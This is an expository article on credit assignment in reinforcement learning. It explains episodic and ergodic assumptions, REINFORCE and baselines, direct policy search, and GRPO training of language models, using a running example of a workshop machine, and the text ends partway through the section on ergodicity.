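# Episodic and ergodic assumptions in reinforcement learning, and how they let rewards be matched to actions

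## Reinforcement learning and the problem of matching rewards to actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from rewards. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being shown the right action. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, energy management and steering high-altitude balloons.

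The learning program is called the *agent*. Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its *environment*, including the rule that computes the reward. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. One step later, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent picks actions from what it observes by following a rule called the *policy*, which usually includes random choice, and it learns by changing this policy.

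Matching rewards to actions is difficult because an agent isn't told which action caused a reward. The reward may be due to the action just before it, to one taken long ago, or to luck. Much of the field handles this by making assumptions about the environment, often without stating them, mainly that it is episodic or that it is ergodic.

### A machine that wears out

For example, a workshop might own one machine, which is either Good or Worn each morning. The agent then decides whether to run it or service it.

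| State today | Action | Reward | State tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 10 | Worn with probability 0.2, otherwise Good |
| Good | service | −5 | Good |
| Worn | run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | service | −5 | Good |

One policy is to run the machine when it is Good and service it when it is Worn. Another is to always run it. A policy can also involve chance, such as servicing a Worn machine with 30% probability each morning and running it otherwise.

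Servicing a Worn machine lowers that day's reward by 9, because the workshop pays 5 when it could have earned 4. From the next morning the machine earns 10 a day instead of 4, and if the agent then keeps running it, the higher earnings last five days on average. The extra 6 a day adds up to an average of 30, all of it earned after the day of the service, so the service gains the workshop 21 overall.

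### Return and discounting

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment. For a task that goes on for ever the plain sum is useless as a yardstick: running a Worn machine until the end of time adds up to infinity, and so does looking after it properly. The usual repair is *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with its distance in the future. Write $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that arrives one step after the action at time $t$. The discounted return is then

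$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. With $\gamma$ close to 1 the distant future counts almost as much as tomorrow. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, the sum is finite; a reward of 1 at every step, for instance, adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The definition also gives a relation between neighbouring returns, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, on which many learning rules depend. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from that state onwards if it follows the policy.

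The discount rate can change which action is right. Take a Worn machine and compare servicing it once, then always running it, with never servicing it at all. The service costs 9 today relative to running. It brings 6 tomorrow for certain, 6 the day after with probability 0.8, 6 on the third day with probability 0.64, and so on. With discounting, the balance is

$$-9 + \frac{6\gamma}{1 - 0.8\gamma}.$$

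At $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to about 10.3 in favour of servicing. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it comes to −4, so the agent does better to leave the machine Worn for ever. The two options are equally good at a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.68. Setting a low $\gamma$ to make learning easier may therefore also change which policy is best.

### Markov decision processes, fully and partly observed

The standard formal description of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount rate, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$ with reward $r$. For the machine, $p(\text{Worn}, 10 \mid \text{Good}, \text{run}) = 0.2$. The table above contains the whole function. An agent that knew this function could compute the best policy by hand, but a reinforcement learner usually starts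 without it and must learn only from its own experience.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A machine that has been Good for fifty days is as likely to wear out today as one that came back from servicing yesterday. If machines became more likely to wear out with age, "Good" alone would not meet this condition, and the modeller would have to include the machine's age in the state. Once we fix a policy, the probabilities of moving between states account for the agent's choices, and the process becomes a *Markov chain*, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities.

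Often the agent cannot see the state. A *partially observed* Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a rule giving the probability of each observation in each state. Suppose the agent saw only the day's takings. If they were 10, the machine was Good this morning, but there is a one-in-five chance that it will be Worn by tomorrow. If they were 4, it is Worn. The latest observation alone is generally a poor basis for choosing an action, so policies in a POMDP choose actions based on the *history*, the record of everything the agent has observed, done and received so far. Matching rewards to actions also becomes harder, because the machine may be in different states on two mornings that look the same to the agent.

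### The credit assignment problem

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called the difficulty the credit-assignment problem. In a complex game such as chess, a program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses, and the problem is to determine which of them deserve credit for a win. One could split the credit evenly among the decisions. Minsky accepted that this works when the decisions are independent enough of one another, but he thought that systems of that kind could solve only weak problems.

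Minsky pointed to the failure of a program by Friedberg that was supposed to learn to write other programs, for tasks as simple as combining two bits of memory. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each of those instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have needed. Minsky attributed this to credit assignment. An instruction is useful only together with the instructions around it, so rewarding each one separately mostly reinforces instructions that happened to be there when the program succeeded.

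His statement of the problem combines questions that researchers now separate. *Temporal* credit assignment identifies which earlier action was responsible for a reward, while *structural* credit assignment identifies which of the many adjustable numbers inside a neural network was responsible. The structural question can be answered well while the temporal one stays open. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) address the temporal question for agents built on neural networks. They define the task as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They also concede that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit. Most methods use the expected return after an action as a stand-in, and Pignatelli and colleagues think the line between credit and a general measure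 of influence is unclear.

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agency, defines credit assignment more broadly in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, as turning feedback into improvements in strategy. This definition also covers voters judging a government and companies deciding whom to fire. His most useful distinction for reinforcement learning is between offline and online learning. An offline learner can run one fixed strategy from beginning to end, record the total reward, and then try another strategy. It can choose between them just by comparing totals. An online learner acts and collects rewards in a single stream while it is still changing its strategy. It may take the decisive action at time 12 and receive the reward at time 32, with nineteen other actions in between, and it can't tell from the reward alone which action mattered.

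### Two gaps in the feedback

The online learner lacks two separate pieces of information, and it is easy to run them together.

The first question is which action caused the reward. Suppose the agent finds the machine Worn on Monday and services it. From Tuesday to Friday it runs the machine and earns 10 a day. On Saturday the machine is Worn again, and running it earns 4. The rewards from Monday to Saturday are −5, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 4. An agent that credits each action with the reward of its own day will conclude that servicing a Worn machine is worth −5 and running one is worth 4, so it will stop servicing and earn 4 a day from then on. Its records are correct, but it credits the rewards from Tuesday to Friday only to running the machine, when Monday's service made them possible.

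Chance makes this worse. The agent took the same action in the same state on Thursday and Friday, but the machine wore out only on Friday. A learner that attributes every change in its results to its own actions will draw many conclusions from such a week, most of them false. One crude remedy, used by the policy-gradient rule, is to credit every action with all the reward that comes after it and rely on many repetitions to cancel the errors.

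The agent also does not know what a different action would have brought. Even if it knew for certain that one decision brought a reward of 30, it could not tell whether to make that decision more often, because the alternative it never took might have brought 20 or 50. Demski's example in *The Credit Assignment Problem* is a company that cannot tell, from quarterly earnings of 100,000 alone, whether to reward or punish its chief executive.

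The *bandit problem*, the simplest task in the field, has this second gap but not the first. It is named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, and each pull pays out at once and has no effect on later pulls, so it is clear which action earned the money. But the agent learns nothing about the other levers. If the best one happens to pay badly on its first try, an agent that always repeats its most successful choice so far may never go back to it. Reinforcement learners therefore have to *explore*, which means sometimes taking actions that look inferior to find out how good they are. In the workshop, finding out what a service is worth costs 5 and loses a day's production.

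Only one of the gaps depends on the other. Both would close if the record also listed, for every morning, what the agent could have expected to earn from then on had it chosen differently. The difference between that figure and the recorded earnings would be a reasonable measure of the action's credit. Ordinary environments don't provide this information. A simulator comes close, because it can be reset to Monday morning and run repeatedly with the other action. A real machine in a workshop can't be reset this way, so only one action can be tried that morning.

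Prediction has neither gap. Suppose that whenever the agent runs a Good machine, it also has to forecast the probability that the machine will be Worn the next morning. Its first forecast is 0.5, and the next morning the machine is Good. The forecast was too high, so the agent lowers it. The observation clearly applies to that forecast, and the agent can also use it to score any other forecast it might have made. The squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and would have been 0.04 for a forecast of 0.2. If the agent keeps making small corrections like this for long enough, its forecast will settle near 0.2.

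Delay alone does not prevent this. A forecast made on day 12 about day 32 can't be corrected for twenty days, but on day 32 it is clear which forecast to correct and in which direction. This holds as long as the forecast does not influence the outcome it predicts, because otherwise a different forecast might have led to a different outcome.

Demski describes the contrast in terms of *gradients*, meaning directions of change that are more likely than not to be improvements. Learning to predict gets gradients "for free" because moving towards what one has observed is always the right direction, but learning to act online does not. He calls this part of his essay intuitive and conjectural. That description fits his larger conclusions about agency better than it fits the two gaps, which follow from the fact that a reward is a single number for the course of action the agent actually took.

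### Two assumptions that make matching possible

An agent with no further knowledge of its environment would have to treat any of its past actions as a possible cause of each reward, and the circumstances of those actions might never recur. Practical methods make assumptions to narrow the possibilities.

The *episodic* assumption is that experience comes in separate stretches, each starting afresh, so the rewards in one stretch do not depend on actions in any other.

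The *ergodic* assumption is that the environment keeps returning to the same states regardless of what happened earlier, so the effects of any one action fade and the agent faces the same choices again. Mathematicians distinguish weaker and stronger versions of this assumption.

The workshop can satisfy either assumption. If the owner installed a new Good machine every Monday, each week would be an episode, and skipping a service one week could do no harm the next. If the workshop keeps its one machine and the agent keeps servicing it when it is Worn, there are no resets, but the machine keeps returning to both Good and Worn, so each morning the agent faces a choice it has faced before. Demski suggests that an agent that can rely on neither assumption would have to learn a model of its environment and use it to work out which actions led to which rewards.

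## Episodes: crediting every action with what follows it

Crediting every action with all later reward is a crude way to match rewards to actions. Episodes limit how much reward each action is credited with, because the credit stops when the episode ends. An episode can be a game of chess, a robot arm's attempt to pick up a cup, or a language model's answer to a question.

### What the episodic assumption contains

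The episodic assumption combines three conditions, and a task can meet some without the others. *Enclosure* means that the rewards in an episode don't depend on actions outside it. A *reset* returns the environment to a start state drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the agent did before. *Independence* means that, under a fixed policy, the outcome of one episode gives no information about the outcome of another.

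All three conditions hold if the owner of the workshop delivers a second-hand, Worn machine every Monday morning and takes it away on Friday evening. If he also sends a bill the following Wednesday for damage to last week's machine, the reset still works but enclosure fails, because this week's rewards depend on last week's actions. If the machines he delivers get older every year, whatever the agent does, enclosure holds but there is no fixed distribution of start states. Independence fails if he buys his machines in yearly batches, some sturdy and some fragile. Each Monday's machine may still come from the same distribution in the long run, but the agent learns little about the next batch from fifty weeks with one.

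Enclosure means that only the actions from Monday to Thursday can have influenced Thursday's reward. It also keeps all the consequences that matter inside the episode, so the agent can add up the rewards without discounting them. The reset makes returns comparable. If one policy earns 30 in a week and another earns 20, the difference comes from the policies or from luck, not from one starting with a better machine. Independence makes averaging efficient, since the typical error of an average over $n$ independent episodes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If all the weeks in a year share a batch, adding more weeks from that year would not remove the error that the batch causes.

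Authors rarely state these conditions. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, did so for the simpler case in which each action is rewarded immediately. He noted that a network's expected reward is a fixed quantity only if the environment draws inputs independently and draws both inputs and rewards from distributions that do not change over time. Otherwise, the quantity the agent is trying to maximise would depend on time and on the history of the system.

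### Deriving REINFORCE

Williams gave the name REINFORCE to a family of rules for improving a policy from rewards alone. Their derivation starts from an identity that statisticians call the likelihood-ratio method. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) traces the method to work from the 1960s.

Let the policy depend on adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in one episode, $G(\tau)$ for the episode's return, and $q_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of that episode under the policy. The expected return is

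$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau q_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau).$$

The agent wants the gradient $\nabla J$, the list of slopes that shows how $J$ changes with each number in $\theta$. Only $q_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so differentiating gives $\sum_\tau G(\tau) \nabla q_\theta(\tau)$. The agent cannot compute this sum, because it does not know the probabilities. But multiplying and dividing each term by $q_\theta(\tau)$ turns the sum into an average over episodes:

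$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau q_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \frac{\nabla q_\theta(\tau)}{q_\theta(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\, \nabla \log q_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

An agent can estimate an average by sampling. It runs some episodes, works out the bracket for each and takes the mean.

The bracket still seems to require the probability of a whole episode, which depends on the unknown environment. That probability is a product: the chance $d(s_0)$ of the start state, then for every step the chance that the policy picks the action, times the chance that the environment responds as it did. The logarithm turns the product into a sum,

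$$\log q_\theta(\tau) = \log d(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and only the middle part depends on $\theta$. The rest vanishes on differentiation. What remains is the REINFORCE rule: after each episode, change $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action taken at time $t$ more likely. The rule pushes in all of these directions at once, in proportion to the return. The agent needs no model of the environment, and it doesn't need to see the true state either: the same derivation works if the policy chooses from observations instead of states.

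The reset lets $d(s_0)$ drop out. Without the reset, this week's starting state would depend on how the agent behaved last week, and therefore on $\theta$. The start term would then have its own gradient, which the rule leaves out.

Williams proved the result for neural networks by imagining one copy of the network for each time step of the episode, all with the same weights, and adding up the copies' contributions. By his theorem, the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward, though a single update may point in any direction.

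### Why undeserved credit cancels

The rule seems far too generous. It credits an action on Thursday with Tuesday's takings, and with any later reward that would have arrived anyway. Both kinds of undeserved credit cancel on average, for the same reason. In any state the probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so raising one must lower others, and

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

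Multiply this by any number that does not depend on which action the agent chose, and the average is still zero.

Tuesday's takings are such a number for Thursday's decision. The agent can therefore leave them out and credit each action only with the rewards after it, as Baxter and Bartlett do in a version of the rule that they credit to Williams:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T\big)\Big],$$

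with $T$ for the end of the episode. This gives the same average with less noise. The only assumption about causes is that an action cannot influence rewards that came before it.

The rule has to count later rewards, because the action may have caused them. Suppose the workshop receives a grant of 100 every Friday, whatever happens, and the rule credits it to Monday's action. If the agent services on half of all Mondays, the grant pushes it towards servicing in half the weeks and equally hard towards running in the others, so the pushes cancel on average. If it services on only one Monday in ten, they still cancel. The pushes towards servicing are nine times rarer but nine times larger, because the gradient of the logarithm divides by the action's probability. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares this to a company that gives its chief executive a fraction of each quarter's earnings.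 Nobody knows whether the bonus is deserved in a given quarter, but the incentive is right on average.

### What a baseline does

A *baseline* is a number $b$ that the agent subtracts from the return $G$, so that it credits actions with $G - b$. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action the agent is judging. Like adding a constant to the return, subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make individual updates much less erratic.

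In this example, the workshop starts every Monday with a Worn machine. The agent's only choice each week is on Monday, when it services the machine with probability $p$ and otherwise runs it. From Tuesday to Friday it always runs the machine. Running all week earns 20. A week that begins with a service earns 28.7 on average, so the true slope of the expected return with respect to $p$ is 8.7. The table shows the agent's estimate of that slope from a single week when $p = 0.5$, with no baseline and with a baseline of 24.4, the average weekly return.

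| Week | Probability | Return | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 24.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on Monday | 0.500 | 20 | −40 | +8.7 |
| Service, Worn again by Wednesday | 0.100 | 17 | +34 | −14.7 |
| Service, Worn again by Thursday | 0.080 | 23 | +46 | −2.7 |
| Service, Worn again by Friday | 0.064 | 29 | +58 | +9.3 |
| Service, Good all week | 0.256 | 35 | +70 | +21.3 |

Both columns average 8.7. Without a baseline, every week reinforces whatever the agent did on Monday, and the agent learns the right action only because the push towards servicing is slightly stronger. With the baseline, a week of running pushes the agent away from running, because 20 is below average, though weeks in which the serviced machine wears out early wrongly push it away from servicing. The baseline reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from about 50 to about 10, so the agent needs roughly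 one twenty-third as many weeks for the same precision.

A baseline can also determine whether the agent learns the right policy at all. The expected update is an average over many updates from the same policy, but the policy changes with every update. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every update makes the chosen action more likely, and an early run of the worse action can make the better one so unlikely that the agent hardly ever tries it again. Williams pointed out that a simple rule of this family always settles on one action and has a nonzero chance of settling on the worse one, even though its expected movement is always towards the better one. With two actions and fixed rewards, any baseline between the two rewards prevents this, because every update then moves towards the better action.

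His analysis gave no basis for choosing among baselines. A running average of past rewards worked well in simulations and became the usual choice, though it does not minimise the variance of the updates. Peter Dayan's simulations with the variance-minimising baseline suggested only a slight gain in speed.

### The price in noise

Crediting an action with everything that follows it also credits it with all the randomness that follows, and this noise grows with the length of the episode.

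Suppose that an agent compares two alternatives for the first action of an episode. One of them raises the return by 1. Every step also adds random noise to the reward, independent from step to step, with variance 1. In an episode of $T$ steps the return has variance $T$. If the agent tries each alternative in $n$ episodes, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of $\sqrt{2T/n}$. For the effect of 1 to stand out at two standard errors, the agent needs

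$$1 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2T}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 8T.$$

The agent needs 8 episodes per alternative if episodes last one step, and 800 if they last 100 steps. Since each of those 800 episodes takes 100 steps, the agent needs 80,000 steps per alternative instead of 8. The total number of steps grows with the square of the episode length.

Leaving out earlier rewards doesn't help here, because the action comes first. A baseline fixed at the start of the episode doesn't help either, because it can't depend on noise that comes later. Leaving out earlier rewards does reduce the noise for later decisions, by half for one in the middle of the episode. Real tasks can have more or less variance than this example. The agent's random choices at other steps add variance, but there is less if only a few steps have noisy rewards.

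Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and that the episodic version was especially slow. This did not surprise him, because the episodic version spreads credit or blame evenly over all past time steps. The same problem arises when an agent without resets treats the time between two visits to the same recurrent state as an episode. Baxter and Bartlett warn that the noise then depends on the time between visits, which tends to grow with the number of states. A critic, which is a learned prediction of future reward, can reduce this noise, but its predictions may be wrong.

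### Scoring whole policies

An agent with episodes can also ignore individual actions completely and learn offline, in Demski's sense, by comparing the average returns of whole policies.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, pushed this idea to its theoretical limit. They wanted a counterpart to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which searches for the best computable model of its environment and plans with it. Their method, ODPS, searches through policies without modelling the environment. The policies are all the programs that a general-purpose computer can run, arranged in a numbered list. Each program takes the history of the episode so far and outputs probabilities for the next action.

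The search proceeds in rounds that they call epochs. In epoch $n$ it does the following:

1. It takes the first $N_n$ programs on the list.
2. It tests each of them for $E_n$ episodes, allowing the program $C_n$ steps of computation per action, and averages the results. The limit is there because some programs would otherwise never finish.
3. It picks the program with the highest average and, if the agent is meant to earn reward while it learns, uses that program for a further $X_n$ episodes.

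All four numbers grow without limit, but at different rates. $E_n$ must grow faster than $N_n$, so that the reliability of the tests improves faster than the number of candidates grows. $X_n$ must grow faster than $N_n E_n$, so that the share of episodes spent on testing shrinks to zero.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the expected return of the program chosen in each epoch converges, in probability, to the best that any computable policy can achieve. If the agent uses its findings as it goes, its average return over all episodes, including the tests, converges to the same value. The core of the proof is short. If the result of a single episode has variance at most $\sigma^2$, then an average over $E_n$ episodes has variance at most $\sigma^2/E_n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that any of the $N_n$ averages is wrong by more than $\varepsilon/4$ is at most

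$$\frac{N_n}{E_n}\cdot\frac{16\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which goes to zero because $N_n/E_n$ does. Dividing the variance by $E_n$ is legitimate only for independent episodes, and comparing averages across programs is fair only if all programs start from the same distribution. So the proof uses all of the episodic assumption while imposing almost nothing on what happens within an episode. The agent may see only part of the state, and the environment may be random.

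For ODPS, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber assume a task with terminating states, a fixed distribution of start states, and episodes whose length has a finite mean and variance, with one bound for all policies. The condition on length excludes games in which some policy could put off the end for ever. The episodes are separate from the outset, and over time the algorithm increases the number of episodes per policy, the computation per program and the number of programs. Demski's essay wrongly says that ODPS makes its episodes longer and longer, so that they have less and less to do with one another, and that this works because the environment keeps returning to the same states. The confusion is understandable, since Glasmachers and Schmidhuber write that their condition on episode length corresponds to "the standard technical assumption of ergodicity", and in places they write "episode" where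 they mean "epoch".

The experiment used a maze with 48 states in a 6-by-8 grid and a terminating state at the right-hand edge. Each episode began in one of two states at the top left. The agent saw a single bit in each state and had two actions. One action moved it right in some rows and left in others, and the other did the opposite. Each action had the reverse of its usual effect 30% of the time. Every step carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the aim was to reach the terminating state quickly.

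The best policy for this maze needs only the last three observations and fits in a table of eight entries. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber therefore replaced the list of all programs with a list of such tables, where the best policy first appears as number 128. They tested $10n$ policies in epoch $n$, for about $n\log(n+1)$ episodes each. The best policy entered the search in epoch 13, but the agent did not pick it reliably until about epoch 20. In the early epochs, each policy was tested for too few episodes, so lucky policies beat good ones. If the logarithm is the natural one, the agent had run about 80,000 test episodes by epoch 20 to choose among 200 small tables.

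This is an inefficient use of episodes, and Glasmachers and Schmidhuber do not present the method as practical. Some of the waste comes from repeating every test from scratch in each epoch. A deeper problem is that one policy's score gives no information about any other policy, even one that differs in a single entry of the table. REINFORCE learns more from each episode, because every episode yields a direction in which to change the policy. However, REINFORCE can get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, whereas ODPS can't.

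### One answer as an episode

Training a language model to solve problems is close to an ideal episodic task. The model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only at the end, when a program checks the final result. The reward for one answer does not depend on any other answer. Entering the prompt again restores the start state with almost no effort, and fresh random draws make the answers independent as long as the model stays the same.

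Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, exploits the cheap reset. The company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for a mathematical model called DeepSeekMath and then made it popular with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It was still in use in October 2026, when *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) described training two agents with it. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. The credit for answer $i$ is

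$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

and every token of the answer gets that same credit. GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The group mean is a baseline computed separately for each prompt. An average over all prompts would be worse, because it would give answers credit for being to easy questions. One could instead train a second network to predict the model's success, but this takes a lot of compute for large models. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined how much is lost by using the group mean instead of a second network. They mainly analysed a simplified form of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard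 deviation and compares each answer to the mean of the *other* answers. The baseline then does not depend on the answer being judged, so the gradient estimate is correct on average. Including the answer's own reward in the mean only shrinks the step by a factor of $(G-1)/G$.

They also rewrote the update as an average over all pairs of answers. Each pair contributes half of

$$\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j)\big]\,(r_i - r_j),$$

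where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the two answers. So a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, and a pair with unequal rewards moves the model from the worse answer towards the better. The error of this estimate has a main part that shrinks as $1/G$ and equals the error of an ideal method that knows the model's true success rate on the prompt. The extra error from using the group mean shrinks faster, as $1/G^2$. Zhou and colleagues consider it negligible at a group size of 64, the number used for DeepSeekMath. Larger groups are not always better, though. With a fixed budget of answers, a larger group means fewer different prompts, and the best size balances the two.

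Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that this weighting makes GRPO maximise an arcsine transformation of the expected reward instead of the expected reward itself.

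Comparison within a group also fails when all the answers are right or all are wrong. Every $A_i$ is then zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model learns nothing from that group's rewards. This matters most for hard problems, where a model may fail 64 times in a row and learn nothing from any of the failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) similarly notes that, for models that look up information, a scoring rule that gives most answers the same score provides little training signal, however many of the answers are wrong. The repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation, which *RePO* (2025) names as a notable limitation of GRPO.

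With right-or-wrong marking, all correct answers in a group get equal credit. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the method therefore doesn't distinguish between a model that spreads its probability over many correct solutions and one that puts all of it on a single solution. Steps within an answer also get equal credit, so a pointless detour in a correct proof earns as much as the decisive step. REINFORCE assigns credit in the same way, which works as long as the model can write enough answers for useful and useless steps to receive different credit on average.

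### When the model acts through tools

The bargain gets worse when a language model works as an agent that runs code, searches the web or operates a computer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, which appeared between January 2024 and July 2026. He compares the typical size of an episode across tasks, where a turn is one response by the model together with the environment's reaction:

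| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

GRPO still gives every action in an episode the same credit. If an agent makes a wrong tool call in its third turn and everything after that is sensible, the sensible actions get the same blame as the mistake. Zhang thinks that a few decisive choices, such as which tool to use or how to debug, often separate success from failure, while most of the other actions are routine. Intermediate actions are also harder to check. A program or a second model can often check a line of algebra, but whether a search query was good depends on what the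 search returns.

Zhang writes that the variance follows no universal rule based on episode length alone, because it also depends on the baseline, on how the actions relate to one another and on which episodes occur. This is sounder than his estimate, early in the survey, that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for an episode of 100 turns than for a single-turn one. The factor of 100 in the earlier calculation of $n = 8T$ came from noise at every step. A task that ends in a single pass or fail has no such noise, and the variance of its reward can never exceed 0.25, whatever the length.

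In such a task, a typical action has a smaller effect. By the same two-standard-error test, an agent needs up to 200 episodes per alternative to detect an action that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, and up to 20,000 for one that raises it by one point. In a long episode of mostly routine actions, most effects will be closer to one point. Zhang reports that in RAGEN, a project that trained agents over several turns, the agents fell into repetitive, safe behaviour when their only feedback came at the end of the episode. He treats this as a failure seen in one study, not as a general law.

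Tools also make resets harder. With pure text, a trainer can stop an answer partway and let the model continue from that point several times. VinePPO does this to judge individual steps without a trained critic. It estimates the chance of success from that point as the share of continuations that succeed. This works because the text so far is nearly the whole state. Once the agent has sent an email or changed a database, feeding the same text back to the model does not undo that action. Web pages may also have changed since the first attempt, and a service may refuse a repeated request. To reset fully, the trainer has to save and restore the environment as well, for example by running the agent in a virtual machine that can return to an earlier snapshot.

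Zhang proves that restoring the full state is enough to measure what an action contributed compared with an alternative. If the trainer returns to the same state, tries both the actual action and the alternative, and continues both in the same way, the average difference in reward is an unbiased measure of that contribution. Records of text, actions and rewards alone are not enough. In his counterexample, a hidden coin toss determines which of two actions occurs, and every recorded reward is 1. In one possible world, switching from the first action to the second would have lost the reward half the time. In another, switching from the second to the first would have done so. The records are identical in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which action is better.

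The counterexample applies to an analyst who works from old logs, or to a second model that reads a finished episode and judges its steps. It does not apply in the same way to REINFORCE or GRPO, because the agent chooses each action by its own random draw, which is independent of the hidden coin given what the agent has observed. Over many episodes each action occurs with heads and tails equally often, so the averages remain correct even though the agent never sees the coin. This averaging requires many episodes, and when the agent uses tools, each episode can take a hundred turns and need a fresh copy of the environment.

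## Ergodicity: what it means for a world to return to the same states

Without resets, an agent faces a choice again only if the environment returns to the same state. Whether it returns depends on both the environment and the policy. For example, an agent that services a Good machine every day will never see it Worn. The definitions therefore start with the Markov chain that a single fixed policy produces. A second set covers the whole decision process, in which the agent can change its policy.

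### The chain under one fixed policy

Suppose the agent runs the machine when it is Good and services it when it is Worn. A Good machine then has a 0.2 probability of being Worn the next morning, and a Worn machine is certain to be Good by then.

A chain is *irreducible* if it can get from every state to every other in one or more steps, as this one can. A state is *recurrent* if the chain returns to it with probability 1 after visiting it, and *transient* if there is some chance that the chain never returns. If the agent always ran the machine, Good would be transient, because the machine would eventually wear out and stay Worn. A chain with finitely many states eventually leaves its transient states and stays in a *recurrent class*, a set of recurrent states that can reach one another but no state outside the set.

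Recurrence gives the agent something close to a reset. By the Markov property, what happens after a visit to Worn does not depend on what happened before it. Under a fixed policy, the stretches between visits to Worn are therefore independent and follow the same distribution, as episodes do, although the agent can't decide when the next stretch begins.

The *period* of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it. If machines wore out after exactly one day of running, the workshop would alternate between Good and Worn, and both states would have period 2. The state on the first day would then determine the state on every later day. A chain is *aperiodic* if every state has period 1. The workshop's chain is aperiodic because a Good machine can stay Good overnight, which gives Good a period of 1, and all states in an irreducible chain have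 the same period. A finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic is *ergodic*.

A *stationary distribution* assigns each state a probability, and these probabilities stay the same after one more step. If $w$ is the stationary probability that the machine is Worn, then $w = 0.2(1-w)$, because only a Good machine can be Worn tomorrow. This gives $w = 1/6$, so in the long run the machine is Worn on one morning in six. The average time between Worn mornings is six days, because the machine stays Good for an average of five mornings after servicing. In any finite irreducible chain, the stationary probability of a state is 1 divided by its mean return time.

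The stationary distribution also gives the *average reward*, the long-run reward per step under a fixed policy $\pi$:

$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T \,\big|\, S_0 = s\big].$$

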